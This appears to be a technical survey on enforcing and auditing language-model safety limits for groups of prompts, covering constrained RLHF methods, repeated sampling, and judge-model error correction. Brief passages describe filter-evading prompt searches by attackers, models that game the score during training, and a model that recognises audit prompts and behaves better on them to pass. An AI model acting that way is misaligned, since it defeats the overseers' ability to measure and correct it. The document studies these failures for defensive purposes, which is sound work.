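1. Find a pair A and U that breaks the inequality. If there is none, stop.
2. For every prompt in A, lower the probability of each word in U by a small fixed amount if these words are too likely, or raise it if they are too unlikely.
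3. Replace the result with the nearest valid set of probabilities, so that none is negative and they add up to 1.

Zhang and colleagues call the general form of this condition generalized multicalibration, and the proof resembles the one for ordinary multicalibration. It relies on a quantity that has a lower bound and falls by at least a fixed amount with every edit. This quantity must be smooth, its gradient must be the gap that the algorithm corrects, and the third step must not increase it. The size of each edit must also be limited. For next-word probabilities, the quantity is the average squared distance between each prompt's probabilities and the average over all prompts. The number of rounds is then at most proportional to B/α², where B is the number of words in the largest set.

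That quantity reaches zero only if the model gives the same probabilities after every prompt, which would make it useless. The edits therefore have to stop once the gaps are small enough.

The text experiment used BERT, an older model that predicts missing words, with six sets of words and prompts that referred to women or men. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.002, about half the bias they had measured. Averaged over ten runs, the gap shrank for six of the 12 combinations of prompt group and word set, stayed the same for four and grew for two. It was still above 0.002 for three. This is weak evidence that the method works on text. The method hardly changed BERT's general ability to predict missing words, with a cross-entropy of 9.9291 before and 9.9285 after.

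The method also does not guarantee a safety limit, because a model that gave dangerous answers equally often in every group would satisfy the inequality. The framework can use a fixed target instead. In an experiment on outlining faces in images, Zhang and colleagues aimed to miss 7.5% of the relevant pixels in every gender and racial group. But the permitted gap grows as a group shrinks, as it does in multicalibration. With α = 0.002, the gap can be 4 percentage points for a group with 5% of prompts and 20 points for one with 1%.

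A larger obstacle is that a violation usually depends on the whole response. No list of single words corresponds to "gives a dangerous dose", and a model has too many possible responses for anyone to edit their probabilities one by one.

### Choosing the best of many samples

The threshold guarantee applies only to responses that the system produces in the same way as the labelled ones. Many systems generate several responses and release the one that scores best, or try again when the filter blocks the first attempt. Either practice can greatly increase the violation rate, even if the model and the score stay the same.

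Suppose a system generates one response per prompt and releases it only if its predicted risk is 2% or less. Half of all prompts are easy, and every response to them is harmless and has a predicted risk of 1%. The other half are hard. Only 2% of responses to hard prompts have a predicted risk of 1%, but half of those are violations. The remaining responses to hard prompts score far above the threshold. Few of the released responses come from hard prompts, so only about 1% of all released responses are violations, which matches the predicted risk.

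Now suppose the system generates up to 50 responses per prompt and releases the first one that passes. A hard prompt has a 64% chance of producing at least one response that scores 1%, and half of such responses are violations. The violation rate among released responses rises to 19% because the extra attempts give each hard prompt more chances to produce a response whose risk the score underestimates.

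Listing hard prompts as a group would help only if the tolerance is small enough. With one response per prompt, the score's mistakes on this group add up to an error of 0.0049, so a tolerance of 0.005 would permit them.

The remedy is to label responses produced by the whole procedure, including the repeated attempts. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, do this for factual questions. They generate a fixed number of answers for each labelled prompt, record the best score among the correct ones, and use these scores to set a cut-off that depends on the prompt. The answers that pass then include at least one correct answer with a chosen probability. This guarantee is useful to someone who can check the answers, but a safety limit requires every released answer to be acceptable.

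### Training against the score

Training a model to produce low scores has the same effect as repeated sampling, but with no limit on the number of attempts. In the example, suppose training makes every response to a hard prompt score 1%, but half of these responses are still violations. The filter would release every response, and a quarter of all responses would be violations.

Training a model to lower its predicted risk score could make its responses safer or merely make them look safer. Both would lower the score, so the score alone can't distinguish them. A developer who trains against one score therefore needs fresh labels afterwards, and preferably a second score that wasn't used in training.

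### Users who look for mistakes

Users can also change the mix of responses. Cherian and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds after some shifts, such as a change in how common the listed groups are. It does not cover a shift towards the hardest prompts within a group.

A shift like this can happen without bad intent. Noh and colleagues deliberately set their cut-offs on easier medical questions and tested them on harder ones. They aimed for 80% of answers to contain no false claims, but only 65% to 77% did, depending on the group. Choosing labelled examples that looked more like the new questions raised the share to between 75% and 84%, but this requires knowing what the new questions look like.

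An attacker can cause a much larger shift by trying different prompts until one gets past the filter, and then reusing or sharing it. Suppose one response in 10,000 in the labelled data came from prompts of this kind. With t = 2% and ε = 0.001, the formula gives a limit of 1,002% on the violation rate for these responses, so all of them could be violations even if the developer had listed them as a group. The guarantee gives no protection against the attack until the developer discovers it, collects many more examples and corrects the score.

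## Can training enforce the constraint for each group or each prompt?

A filter leaves the model unchanged, so people in a failing group get refusals instead of better answers. Training can improve the answers, but an average constraint does little to correct failures in small groups. Researchers have tried several stricter constraints instead. The table shows what each one limits and what it can miss.

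| What training limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The mean cost in each listed group | Groups that are not on the list or are too rare to measure |
| The mean cost, with every safe response counted as zero | A small group with mostly unsafe responses |
| The share of prompts that get much worse | A group no larger than the permitted share |
| The cost of each training prompt | Prompts unlike those in training |
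| The whole distribution of costs | Failures that are concentrated in one group |

### One multiplier for each group

The most direct approach is to maximize the mean reward subject to r(g) ≤ ε for every group g on a list. As in Safe RLHF, the Lagrangian method turns constraints into penalties, but each group now has its own multiplier λ(g). Training maximizes

E[R(x, y)] − Σ λ(g)·(r(g) − ε)

Let c(x, y) be 1 if the response is a violation and 0 otherwise. The rate r(g) is then E[c(x, y)·g(x)] / μ(g), and substituting this gives

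E[R(x, y) − W(x)·c(x, y)] + ε·Σ λ(g), where W(x) = Σ λ(g)·g(x) / μ(g)

So the penalty for a violation on prompt x is the sum of λ(g)/μ(g) over the groups that contain x. After each change to the model, training updates every multiplier:

λ(g) ← max(0, λ(g) + η·(r(g) − ε))

When each group has its own multiplier, a failing group's multiplier keeps rising however well the model does on other groups. A single multiplier may not rise, because good results on other prompts can offset the group's failures.

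In the earlier example, medical prompts were 20% of the total and non-English prompts 30%. Suppose their multipliers are 1 and 0.6. The penalty for a violation is then 5 points on an English medical prompt, 2 on a non-English prompt about something else, and 7 on a non-English medical prompt. The penalty for the overlap is always the sum of the other two. If the overlap fails much more often than either group as a whole, as it did in that example, it has to be listed as a separate group to get a larger penalty than this sum.

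Long lists of groups make the multipliers noisy. If an update uses 100 prompts from a group and the true violation rate is 1%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1 percentage point. If a group makes up 0.05% of prompts, an update would need about 200,000 random prompts to include 100 from that group. With a multiplier of 1, each violation in that group would also carry a penalty of 2,000 points, so training would go through long stretches with no penalty from the group, interrupted by sudden, very large ones. A developer can avoid this by drawing a fixed number of prompts from each group, but 1,000 groups with 100 prompts each could require up to 100,000 responses per update. Fewer are needed when groups overlap, because one prompt counts towards all of its groups.

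The method also assumes that some model can meet all the limits. If none can, as with the questions about drug interactions, the multiplier for the failing group grows until it outweighs everything else, unless the developer caps it.

Hounie and colleagues cite Cat-DPO, a 2026 method that extends the average constraint to separate categories of unsafe content. Most other research on groups has dealt with groups of people, which is a different problem.

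### Groups of people instead of groups of prompts

People may disagree about which response to a prompt is better, so a model trained on everyone's preferences can serve some of them badly. In 2024 Ramesh and colleagues proposed group-robust preference optimization, which trains the model to reduce the largest loss of any group. But a group with very inconsistent preferences may have a high loss whatever the model does, and training then concentrates on that group even if it could help other groups more.

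Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, set a minimum level of welfare for a protected group. They learn one reward r₁ from the preferences of the main population and another, r₂, from those of the protected group. Training then solves

maximize E[r₁] − η·(distance from the original model) subject to E[r₂] ≥ J

where J is the minimum and η now sets the price of moving away from the original model. For a given multiplier λ, the best model multiplies the original probability of each response by exp((r₁ + λr₂)/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that η is 1 and the original model is equally likely to give two responses. The main population values the first at 1 and the second at 0, and the protected group values them the other way round. With λ = 0, the model gives the first response 73% of the time. With λ = 1, it gives each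 response half the time, which is enough to meet a minimum of J = 0.5.

This reduces the problem to finding one number, and Latham and Moharrami prove bounds on how far the result can fall short of the minimum. But they stress that the guarantee is for an average over prompts, not for each prompt, so the model could score well for the protected group on most topics and very badly on one. The minimum is also hard to interpret because, as with the cost model in Safe RLHF, comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. A developer therefore has to either put the rewards on a meaningful scale first or require an improvement over the original model.

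*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* covers many overlapping groups, but they too are groups of users. Everyone faces the same prompt with the same few candidate answers. For each group, the algorithm keeps a set of probabilities for the answers, and a weight. It then works as follows:

1. When a user arrives, it mixes the probabilities of all the groups the user belongs to, according to their weights.
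2. The user compares two answers.
3. In each of the user's groups, the algorithm makes the winner more likely relative to the loser. It also gives more weight to groups whose probabilities favored the winner more than the mixture did.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. The paper proves that in every group, no fixed set of probabilities beats this policy in comparisons by more than a certain margin. Both must stay close to a reference policy. Training separately for every combination of K groups could require 2^K policies, but this margin depends only on the logarithm of K.

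The margin is still wide for small groups. With six answers, a million users, 95% confidence and the closeness limit from the paper's experiments, the formula gives a margin of about 27 percentage points for a group with 5% of users if the list has 10 groups, and about 37 points if it has 1,000. For a group with 0.05% of users, the margin is more than 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing.

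The algorithm did better than these bounds in an experiment with 3,369 people who had rated four coffees. The experiment measured distortion, which is the average satisfaction a group would get from its best fixed set of probabilities divided by what it actually got. A distortion of 1 matches that benchmark, and higher is worse. The worst of six overlapping groups had a distortion of 1.08 with the group method and 1.28 with a method that used the same probabilities for everyone. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so training on the whole population left the worst group worse off than no training. In a second experiment, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of different people, and the worst group's distortion was 1.07 with the group method and 1.36 with the single set of probabilities.

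The same mathematics could apply to groups of prompts if every prompt had the same short list of options, such as answering, refusing or referring the user to a person. It does not apply to free-form responses, which differ from prompt to prompt.

### Counting only the unsafe part of the cost

Peng and colleagues' rectified policy optimization (RePO) needs no list of groups. It replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. The mean of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, so requiring a rectified mean of zero is the same as requiring every response to be safe.

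In each round, the algorithm splits a batch of responses into safe ones, whose cost is zero or below, and unsafe ones, whose cost is above zero. For safe responses, it trains the model only to increase the reward. For unsafe responses, it trains the model to increase (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). It then raises λ in proportion to the batch's mean rectified cost, up to a fixed cap. Because λ never falls, the weight on the cost of the remaining unsafe responses does not shrink as it does in Safe RLHF.

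The table shows the share of unsafe responses after training, according to two judges. The last column gives the change in the reward model's average helpfulness score.

| Model and training | Unsafe, judged by the cost model | Unsafe, judged by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 56.0% | 76.3% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 9.4% | 48.8% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 3.9% | 28.0% | +1.01 |
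| Llama3.2-3B before training | 58.4% | 78.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 23.3% | 54.1% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | 8.5% | 31.4% | +0.16 |

RePO produced safer models than Safe RLHF with no loss of helpfulness by this measure. The GPT-4 results are the stronger evidence, because the cost model that judged the responses was also the one used in training. (GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so the two columns are not directly comparable.)

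But the constraint of zero unsafe responses was not met, and the method doesn't control where the remaining ones occur. If the mean rectified cost is m, the mean within a group g can be as high as m/μ(g). The 3.9% of Alpaca-7B's responses that were still unsafe could in principle all come from one kind of prompt that makes up 4% of the test. Peng and colleagues report that RePO also did well across the subcategories of the GPT-4 test, which makes such an extreme case less likely.

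### Limiting the share of prompts that get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab use a chance constraint to preserve a model's safety while it learns a new task. The constraint allows at most 5% of the safety examples to have a degradation Z above 0.1, where Z is again the drop in the log-probability of the desired safe response.

Training cannot use this count directly. A tiny change to the model usually moves no example across the threshold, so the gradient is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a smoother quantity that is never smaller:

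average of max(1 + β·(Z − τ), 0) ≤ α

An example at the threshold τ counts as 1, and one further above it counts as more. With their main settings of τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05, this simplifies to

average of max(Z, 0) ≤ 0.005

In these experiments, the chance constraint became a limit on a rectified average, similar to the one in RePO. This limit is far stricter than the original count. An example with a degradation of 2 counts as 20 violations, so at most 0.25% of the examples can get that much worse, instead of the 5% allowed by the original count.

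The next step is to keep training within this limit. Let L be the loss on the new task, and let h be the left side of the smooth constraint minus the right, so that h is positive when the constraint is broken. The method computes the usual direction for improving the task, −∇L, and checks how fast it would raise h. If the rise is acceptable, the method changes nothing. Otherwise it moves in the direction

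d = −∇L − λ·∇h, with λ = max(0, (κ·h − ∇h·∇L) / ‖∇h‖²)

where κ sets how quickly training must repair a violation. This is the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. For example, if h is exactly zero, the usual direction is (3, 4) and h rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), the corrected direction is (0, 4). The method calculates λ afresh at every step, so it needs no multiplier that adjusts gradually.

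The guarantee assumes that each training step uses all the safety examples, but in practice training uses small batches. A random batch of 10 would miss a group that makes up 5% of the examples about 60% of the time.

In the main experiment, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three open models on 5,000 safe responses. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, half from a new task and half harmful requests with answers. A classifier judged the models' responses to 700 other harmful prompts. The table shows the results when the new task was school mathematics.

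| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 54.6% | 78.6% |
| Harmful responses after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.7% | 68.1% | 89.4% |
| Harmful responses with the chance constraint | 36.0% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
| Mathematics accuracy before fine-tuning | 17.0% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Mathematics accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.3% | 30.0% | 35.5% |
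| Mathematics accuracy with the chance constraint | 26.7% | 32.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept harmful responses close to their earlier level, but it reduced usefulness by varying amounts. Qwen-3.5-4B gained only about a fifth of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning would have added, and Llama-3.1-8B gained about half. The loss was much smaller on two easier tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news stories, where accuracy stayed within about 5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. The method also roughly doubles the time per training step.

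The constraint limits only how much worse the model gets, so it doesn't fix existing failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the test prompts before fine-tuning, and the constraint preserved that rate. A model that always fails on one group before fine-tuning can still fail on that group afterward and satisfy the constraint.

The results for the worst prompts are also less clear than the overall rates. For Qwen-3.5-9B, the classifier's harm probability at the 90th percentile rose from 0.78 to between 0.82 and 0.86 after fine-tuning, depending on the task. This rise is small and may be noise, but it appeared on all three tasks.

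### A limit for each training prompt

Hounie and colleagues go further and set a constraint for every training example. In their safety experiment, the model must stay close to a helpful reference model on ordinary instructions. The probability of a standard refusal must be above a minimum on every unsafe prompt and below a maximum on every safe one. These constraints limit both harmful compliance and wrongful refusals.

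Each example has its own multiplier, which training updates whenever the example appears in a batch. The multiplier rises when the example violates its constraint and falls when the example satisfies it. The method also adds a squared penalty, because the ordinary Lagrangian method can fail to find a good solution for neural networks.

Some constraints may be impossible to meet, for example when a harmless prompt has the wrong label. A relaxed version lets the model exceed the limit on an example by u, with a penalty of βu². At the best solution, u equals λ/(2β), where λ is the example's multiplier. The model therefore gets the most leeway on examples whose constraints most worsen the training objective. This is sensible for a wrong label but risky for a neglected group, because the method cannot distinguish impossible constraints from difficult ones.

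The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on about 12,000 unsafe prompts. The table shows how often it refused new unsafe prompts, how often a cost model rated its responses to a second set of prompts harmless, and how often GPT-5.1 judged its answers to ordinary instructions better than the original model's.

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless on second set | Win rate for helpfulness |
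|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 29.9% | 50.0% |
| Average constraint, loose | 39.7% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Average constraint, medium | 70.0% | 88.0% | 44.2% |
| Average constraint, strict | 100% | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| Constraint on every prompt | 99.8% | 96.6% | 45.0% |
| Relaxed, β = 20 | 73.0% | 76.6% | 46.8% |
| Relaxed, β = 5 | 21.0% | 45.8% | 49.9% |

A strict average constraint was just as safe in this test, but it lowered helpfulness by 8.8 points, compared with 5.0 for constraining every prompt. The relaxed version is harder to recommend because, with β = 20, its responses to the second set were harmless less often than those under the medium average constraint, although it refused about as many unsafe prompts and was more helpful.

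In a separate experiment, small models had to decide whether to call a software tool, ask the user for missing information or say that they could not help. With an average constraint, Llama-3.2-1B scored 87.1 out of 100 on its best category and 60.2 on its worst, which was questions that needed more information. With a constraint on every example, it scored between 77 and 80 on all three categories. The worst-category score under the average constraint varied a lot between runs, but a second model also improved in that category, by a smaller amount, from 75.8 to 80.9, with almost no loss in the other two. This is some evidence that constraints on individual examples can help a weak group even when nobody has listed it, at least if training includes enough examples of it.

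Per-prompt constraints may not help on new prompts. A new prompt has no multiplier of its own, so the model is safe on it only if what it learned from the training prompts carries over. When Hounie and colleagues trained on an earlier safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, the constraints changed the model's behavior on the training examples but hardly changed it on test examples. The researchers then switched to BeaverTails, a larger dataset, and kept only prompts from three common categories on which all annotators agreed. The method worked on this data, but the amount of data is unlikely to be the reason, since only about 12,000 prompts remained after filtering. Cleaner labels and a narrower range of prompts are at least as plausible as explanations.

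### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full distribution of the trained model's costs with that of a reference model. They aim for stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. For example, if 3% of the reference model's responses have a cost above 5, at most 3% of the trained model's responses may.

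This condition is hard to optimize, so training uses a substitute. It sorts the costs of each model from lowest to highest and compares them percentile by percentile. Let Q(q) be the cost at percentile q. The constraint is

sum over percentiles of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) ≥ κ

where the sum is an integral over q from 0 to 1. A multiplier puts more weight on this quantity when it falls short of κ.

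The substitute adds up the improvement at every percentile where the new model is safer but subtracts nothing where it is worse. As Chittepu and colleagues note, it does not by itself establish dominance. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 0, while 95% of the new model's responses cost −4 and 5% cost 20. The sum is 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, which passes if κ is 3. The mean cost fell by only 2.8, so a constraint requiring the mean to fall by 3 would have rejected this model.

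The sum is always at least as large as the fall in the mean, because the two differ only in the losses that the sum ignores. Any model that lowers the mean by κ therefore passes, so this version is weaker than requiring the mean to fall by κ. Chittepu and colleagues also propose a weighted version that can concentrate on the highest costs. If it counted only the worst 5% of responses, it would reject the model in the example.

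The method may work better than the formula suggests, since training can improve percentiles that the constraint doesn't force it to improve. Chittepu and colleagues report more harmless responses than with Safe RLHF on both BeaverTails and HarmBench, a separate test of harmful requests, with competitive helpfulness.

### Why a limit on the tail does not protect a group

Suppose a test has 10,000 prompts, of which 500 are in Portuguese. Model A fails on 500 prompts spread evenly over all languages, including 25 of the Portuguese ones. Model B fails on all 500 Portuguese prompts and no others. Each failure scores 1 and every other response scores 0.

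| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts over the threshold | 5% | 5% |
| Portuguese prompts over the threshold | 5% | 100% |
| Other prompts over the threshold | 5% | 0% |
| Chance constraint with α = 5% | Met | Met |
| Limit of 10% in every language | Met | Broken |

The chance constraint cannot distinguish between the models because it depends only on the list of costs, not on which prompts they belong to. The mean, the rectified mean and stochastic dominance also depend only on this list. Swapping the costs of two prompts changes none of these, but it can change a group's violation rate.

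A developer could lower α, but α, like a limit on the average, would have to shrink in proportion to the group's size. Keeping the share of failing Portuguese prompts below 10% would require an α of 0.5%. The constraint would then limit failures scattered over all other prompts just as strictly, which could make the model much less helpful.

Limiting the mean cost of the worst prompts can protect large groups. If the worst 5% of prompts have a mean cost of at most 0.1, so does every group with at least 5% of prompts, because no such group can have a higher mean than the worst 5%. This is a limit on CVaR, which the weighted method of Chittepu and colleagues can express. But if every cost is 0 or 1, the limit allows at most 0.5% of all prompts to fail, so it is equivalent to a tighter limit on the average. It also gives little protection to smaller groups. For example, every prompt could fail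 in a group with 0.05% of prompts, because the limit allows ten times that many failures.

The smooth constraint of Entesari and Fazlyab protects large groups for a similar reason. The original count allowed a group with 5% of the safety examples to get worse by any amount, but the smooth version limits that group's mean degradation to 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1. For a group with 0.05% of the examples, the limit is 10, which is far too loose to protect it.

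These results describe what the constraints permit. If a model is trained under a chance constraint, its failures will not necessarily all fall in one group. The earlier evidence on languages and fine-tuning suggests that failures can cluster, but we need results by group to measure how much they cluster under each constraint.

### Tests on groups left out of training

An informative test would leave one group out of training, such as one language or one category of harm, and then measure harmful responses and wrongful refusals in that group. The main experiments on these methods test on new prompts but do not leave out a group.

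Hounie and colleagues measured refusals on 600 new prompts, 200 from each of the three categories used in training: violence, financial and property crime, and privacy violations. Entesari and Fazlyab report overall rates for their 700 prompts. Peng and colleagues compare subcategories, but did not select those subcategories to differ from the training data. Of these tests, HarmBench, the second one Chittepu and colleagues used, differs most from the training data, but a model's overall score on it could improve even if the model still fails on one group of prompts.

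BeaverTails would make such a test fairly easy to run, because it labels prompts with 14 categories of harm and Hounie and colleagues used only three. A researcher could train on the same three categories with an average constraint and with each of the stricter constraints, choose versions of the model that are about equally helpful, and compare their violation rates in each of the other 11 categories.

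## How is a model audited on groups named in advance?

An audit on named groups estimates the violation rate in each group and compares it with a limit. The statistics would be simple if people labelled every response, but most audits rely on a judge model, whose error rates can differ between groups by more than the violation rates do.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down the groups, the limit, the confidence level and the number of responses per group before collecting anything.
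2. Draw prompts at random within each group and collect a response to each one.
3. Label every response with the judge, and have people label a random part of them.
4. Use the human labels to correct for the judge's errors, separately in each group.
5. Report an upper bound on each group's violation rate, and pass only the groups whose bound is below the limit.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calls it gerrymandering to choose the groups after seeing the results. A developer who finds that a model often fails on questions about drug doses could fold them into a larger group of medical questions, which might then pass. The number of responses also has to stay fixed, because stopping as soon as the results look good invalidates the usual bound.

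### How many responses a group needs

If the true violation rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no violations in n responses is 0.99ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, which is why, as stated earlier, 299 responses without a violation show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

An audit can also allow a few violations if it uses more responses. After k violations, the upper bound on a group's violation rate is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Keeping that bound below 1% requires at least 473 responses if there is one violation, 628 if there are two and 773 if there are three.

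Good models often fail the smallest possible audit, which allows no violations. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 299 responses. deVadoss accounts for this in an example with a 5% limit and 97.5% confidence. There, 72 responses are enough if none is a violation, but giving a group with a true rate of 2% an 80% chance of passing takes 312.

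An overall audit reveals little about a small group. Suppose a model fails on 15% of prompts in a group that makes up 1% of traffic, and on 2% of all others. The model passes an audit of 400 random prompts 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost every time, because its overall failure rate is below 5%. Only about four of the 400 prompts come from the group. Even if the model handles all four safely, this shows only that its failure rate on the group is below 60%.

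### Correcting for many groups

The more groups an audit tests, the more likely a bad model is to pass at least one test by luck. If 50 separate groups all have a true failure rate of 1% and each gets its own test at 95% confidence, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the groups. With 50 groups, each gets 0.1%. Since 0.99ⁿ first falls below 0.1% at n = 688, the audit needs 688 responses per group, or 34,400 in all. The correction also works for overlapping groups, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

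With 1,000 groups, the number per group is only 986, although the total is then close to a million unless the groups overlap.

Good models are also more likely to fail the stricter test. With 688 responses per group, a model with a true violation rate of 0.1% in every group would have at least one violation in about half of the 50 groups. Allowing up to three violations in about 1,300 responses per group raises each group's chance of passing to 96%, but nearly doubles the size of the audit.

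The shares of the 5% don't have to be equal. A developer could give half of it to the rarest group, which would need 368 responses instead of 688, while each of the other 49 would need 755. This is worthwhile if prompts from the rare group are hard to find, but the developer has to choose the shares in advance.

All of these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. If a developer makes 688 prompts by rewording 50 originals, the audit contains much less information than one with 688 independent prompts. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated a similar problem with eight equally good systems and 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found a nonexistent difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each project as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

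### Finding the prompts

A random sample of all traffic would need about 138,000 prompts to include 690 from a group that makes up 0.5% of traffic. If software can tell which prompts belong to the group, the developer has to sort all 138,000 prompts but label only 690 responses. Writing prompts for the group takes even less work, but the audit then doesn't measure the group's failure rate in real use.

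A model might also recognize test prompts and behave better on them. In another of deVadoss's calculations, a system has a true failure rate of 6%, above the 5% limit. It recognizes every test prompt and fails 60% less often on those, so it passes an audit of 400 prompts 74% of the time. If the auditor instead picks real traffic at random and keeps the selection secret until afterwards, the system passes 0.2% of the time.

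Choosing risky prompts finds rare violations faster, and weighting can correct the resulting bias. Suppose that 1% of a group's responses have high risk scores and 20% of those are violations, compared with 0.1% of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about three violations. A sample of 500 high-risk responses and 500 others would contain about 100. The raw rate in that sample is about 10%, but weighting each half by its share of the group gives the right answer:

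0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

The weights also affect the uncertainty. A single violation among the 500 ordinary responses would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, so the rule of 299 responses no longer applies.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this kind of sampling to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its policies. The system samples risky and widely viewed posts more often, then corrects its estimates for this. One daily sample provides separate estimates by country, part of the site and age of content. The system has run for more than a year, with a language model labelling the posts. The model took about a fifteenth of the time that human reviewers took and cost less than a tenth as much.

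### When the judge makes mistakes

Let r be the true violation rate in a group. If the judge catches a share h of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless responses, it flags

q = h·r + f·(1 − r)

of all responses. Suppose that 1% of answers to medical questions and 1% of crime stories are violations, and the judge catches 80% of the violations in both groups. It wrongly flags 2% of the harmless medical answers but 10% of the harmless crime stories, perhaps because they contain violence. The apparent violation rates are

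- medical questions: 0.80 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.8%
- crime stories: 0.80 × 1% + 0.10 × 99% ≈ 10.7%

The model appears to fail almost four times as often on crime stories as on medical answers, although the true failure rates are equal. About 70% of the flags on medical answers and more than 90% of those on crime stories are wrong, as happens in screening for a rare disease.

Solving the equation for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

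r = (q − f) / (h − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula for language-model judges, along with a confidence interval that covers uncertainty about h and f. The formula gives 1% for both groups when it uses each group's own error rates, but −4.4% for medical questions and 6.4% for crime stories when it uses the average false-flag rate of 6%.

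A judge can vary this much in practice. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. The researchers then simulated four agents and corrected each one's success rate using the judge's average error rates. The largest error was 24.5 percentage points, and the corrected rates did not put the agents in the right order in any of 250 trials.

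Estimating error rates separately for each group solves this problem only if the estimates are very accurate. In the medical group, an error of half a percentage point in f shifts the corrected rate by about 0.6 points, which is large when the limit is 1%. Estimating f to within a quarter of a point would take about 12,000 human-labelled harmless responses, far more than the 690 responses needed to audit the group by hand.

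Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a pass-or-fail test. They translate the limit on violations into a limit on flags and subtract a margin for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. For the medical group, a 1% limit on violations becomes a 2.8% limit on flags. If people have labelled 10 violations and 990 harmless responses, the margin at 95% confidence is almost 0.8 points, so a model passes only if the judge flags no more than about 2.0% of its responses. The judge would flag about 2% of responses even from a model with no violations, so that model would pass only about half of its audits. The test is more useful for higher limits. In one comparison with a 25% limit, a sufficiently accurate judge makes the test more powerful than the human labels alone.

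Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats using the same human labels for a direct estimate. By their formula, if 1% of responses are violations and the judge catches 80% of them, the correction is better only if the judge wrongly flags less than about 0.5% of harmless responses. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

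A cruder bound doesn't require f. Wrong flags can only raise q, so the true rate can't be higher than q/h. This limit is 3.5% for the medical questions and 13.4% for the crime stories, so the bound is most useful when the judge flags very little. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a job, has a judge that flags too much. Its main results are therefore a lower bound, which counts only the violations that software can verify, and an uncorrected estimate. It uses the corrected figure only to check how much judge error could matter.

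### The wording of the judge's instructions

A judge's error rates depend on both the model and its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to grade the same responses, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests.

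The measured harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending only on which of 12 versions of the instructions the judge received. Some versions required the judge to assess each claim separately, and some gave it the role of an expert, but ordinary differences in phrasing mattered more. Among versions with the same structure and role, DeepSeek V3's rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

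The effect was concentrated in copyright requests, where the share of responses rated harmful varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Larsen also found verdicts on copyright unusually unstable, and reasonable people may disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions were most accurate.

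Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared the scoring systems of five safety benchmarks. A scoring system includes the judge, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe. They used all five systems to score 13 open models' responses to the prompts from each benchmark. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of responses to that benchmark's own prompts unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer rated about 12% of the same responses unsafe.

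Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation in a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across sets of prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the pattern suggestive.

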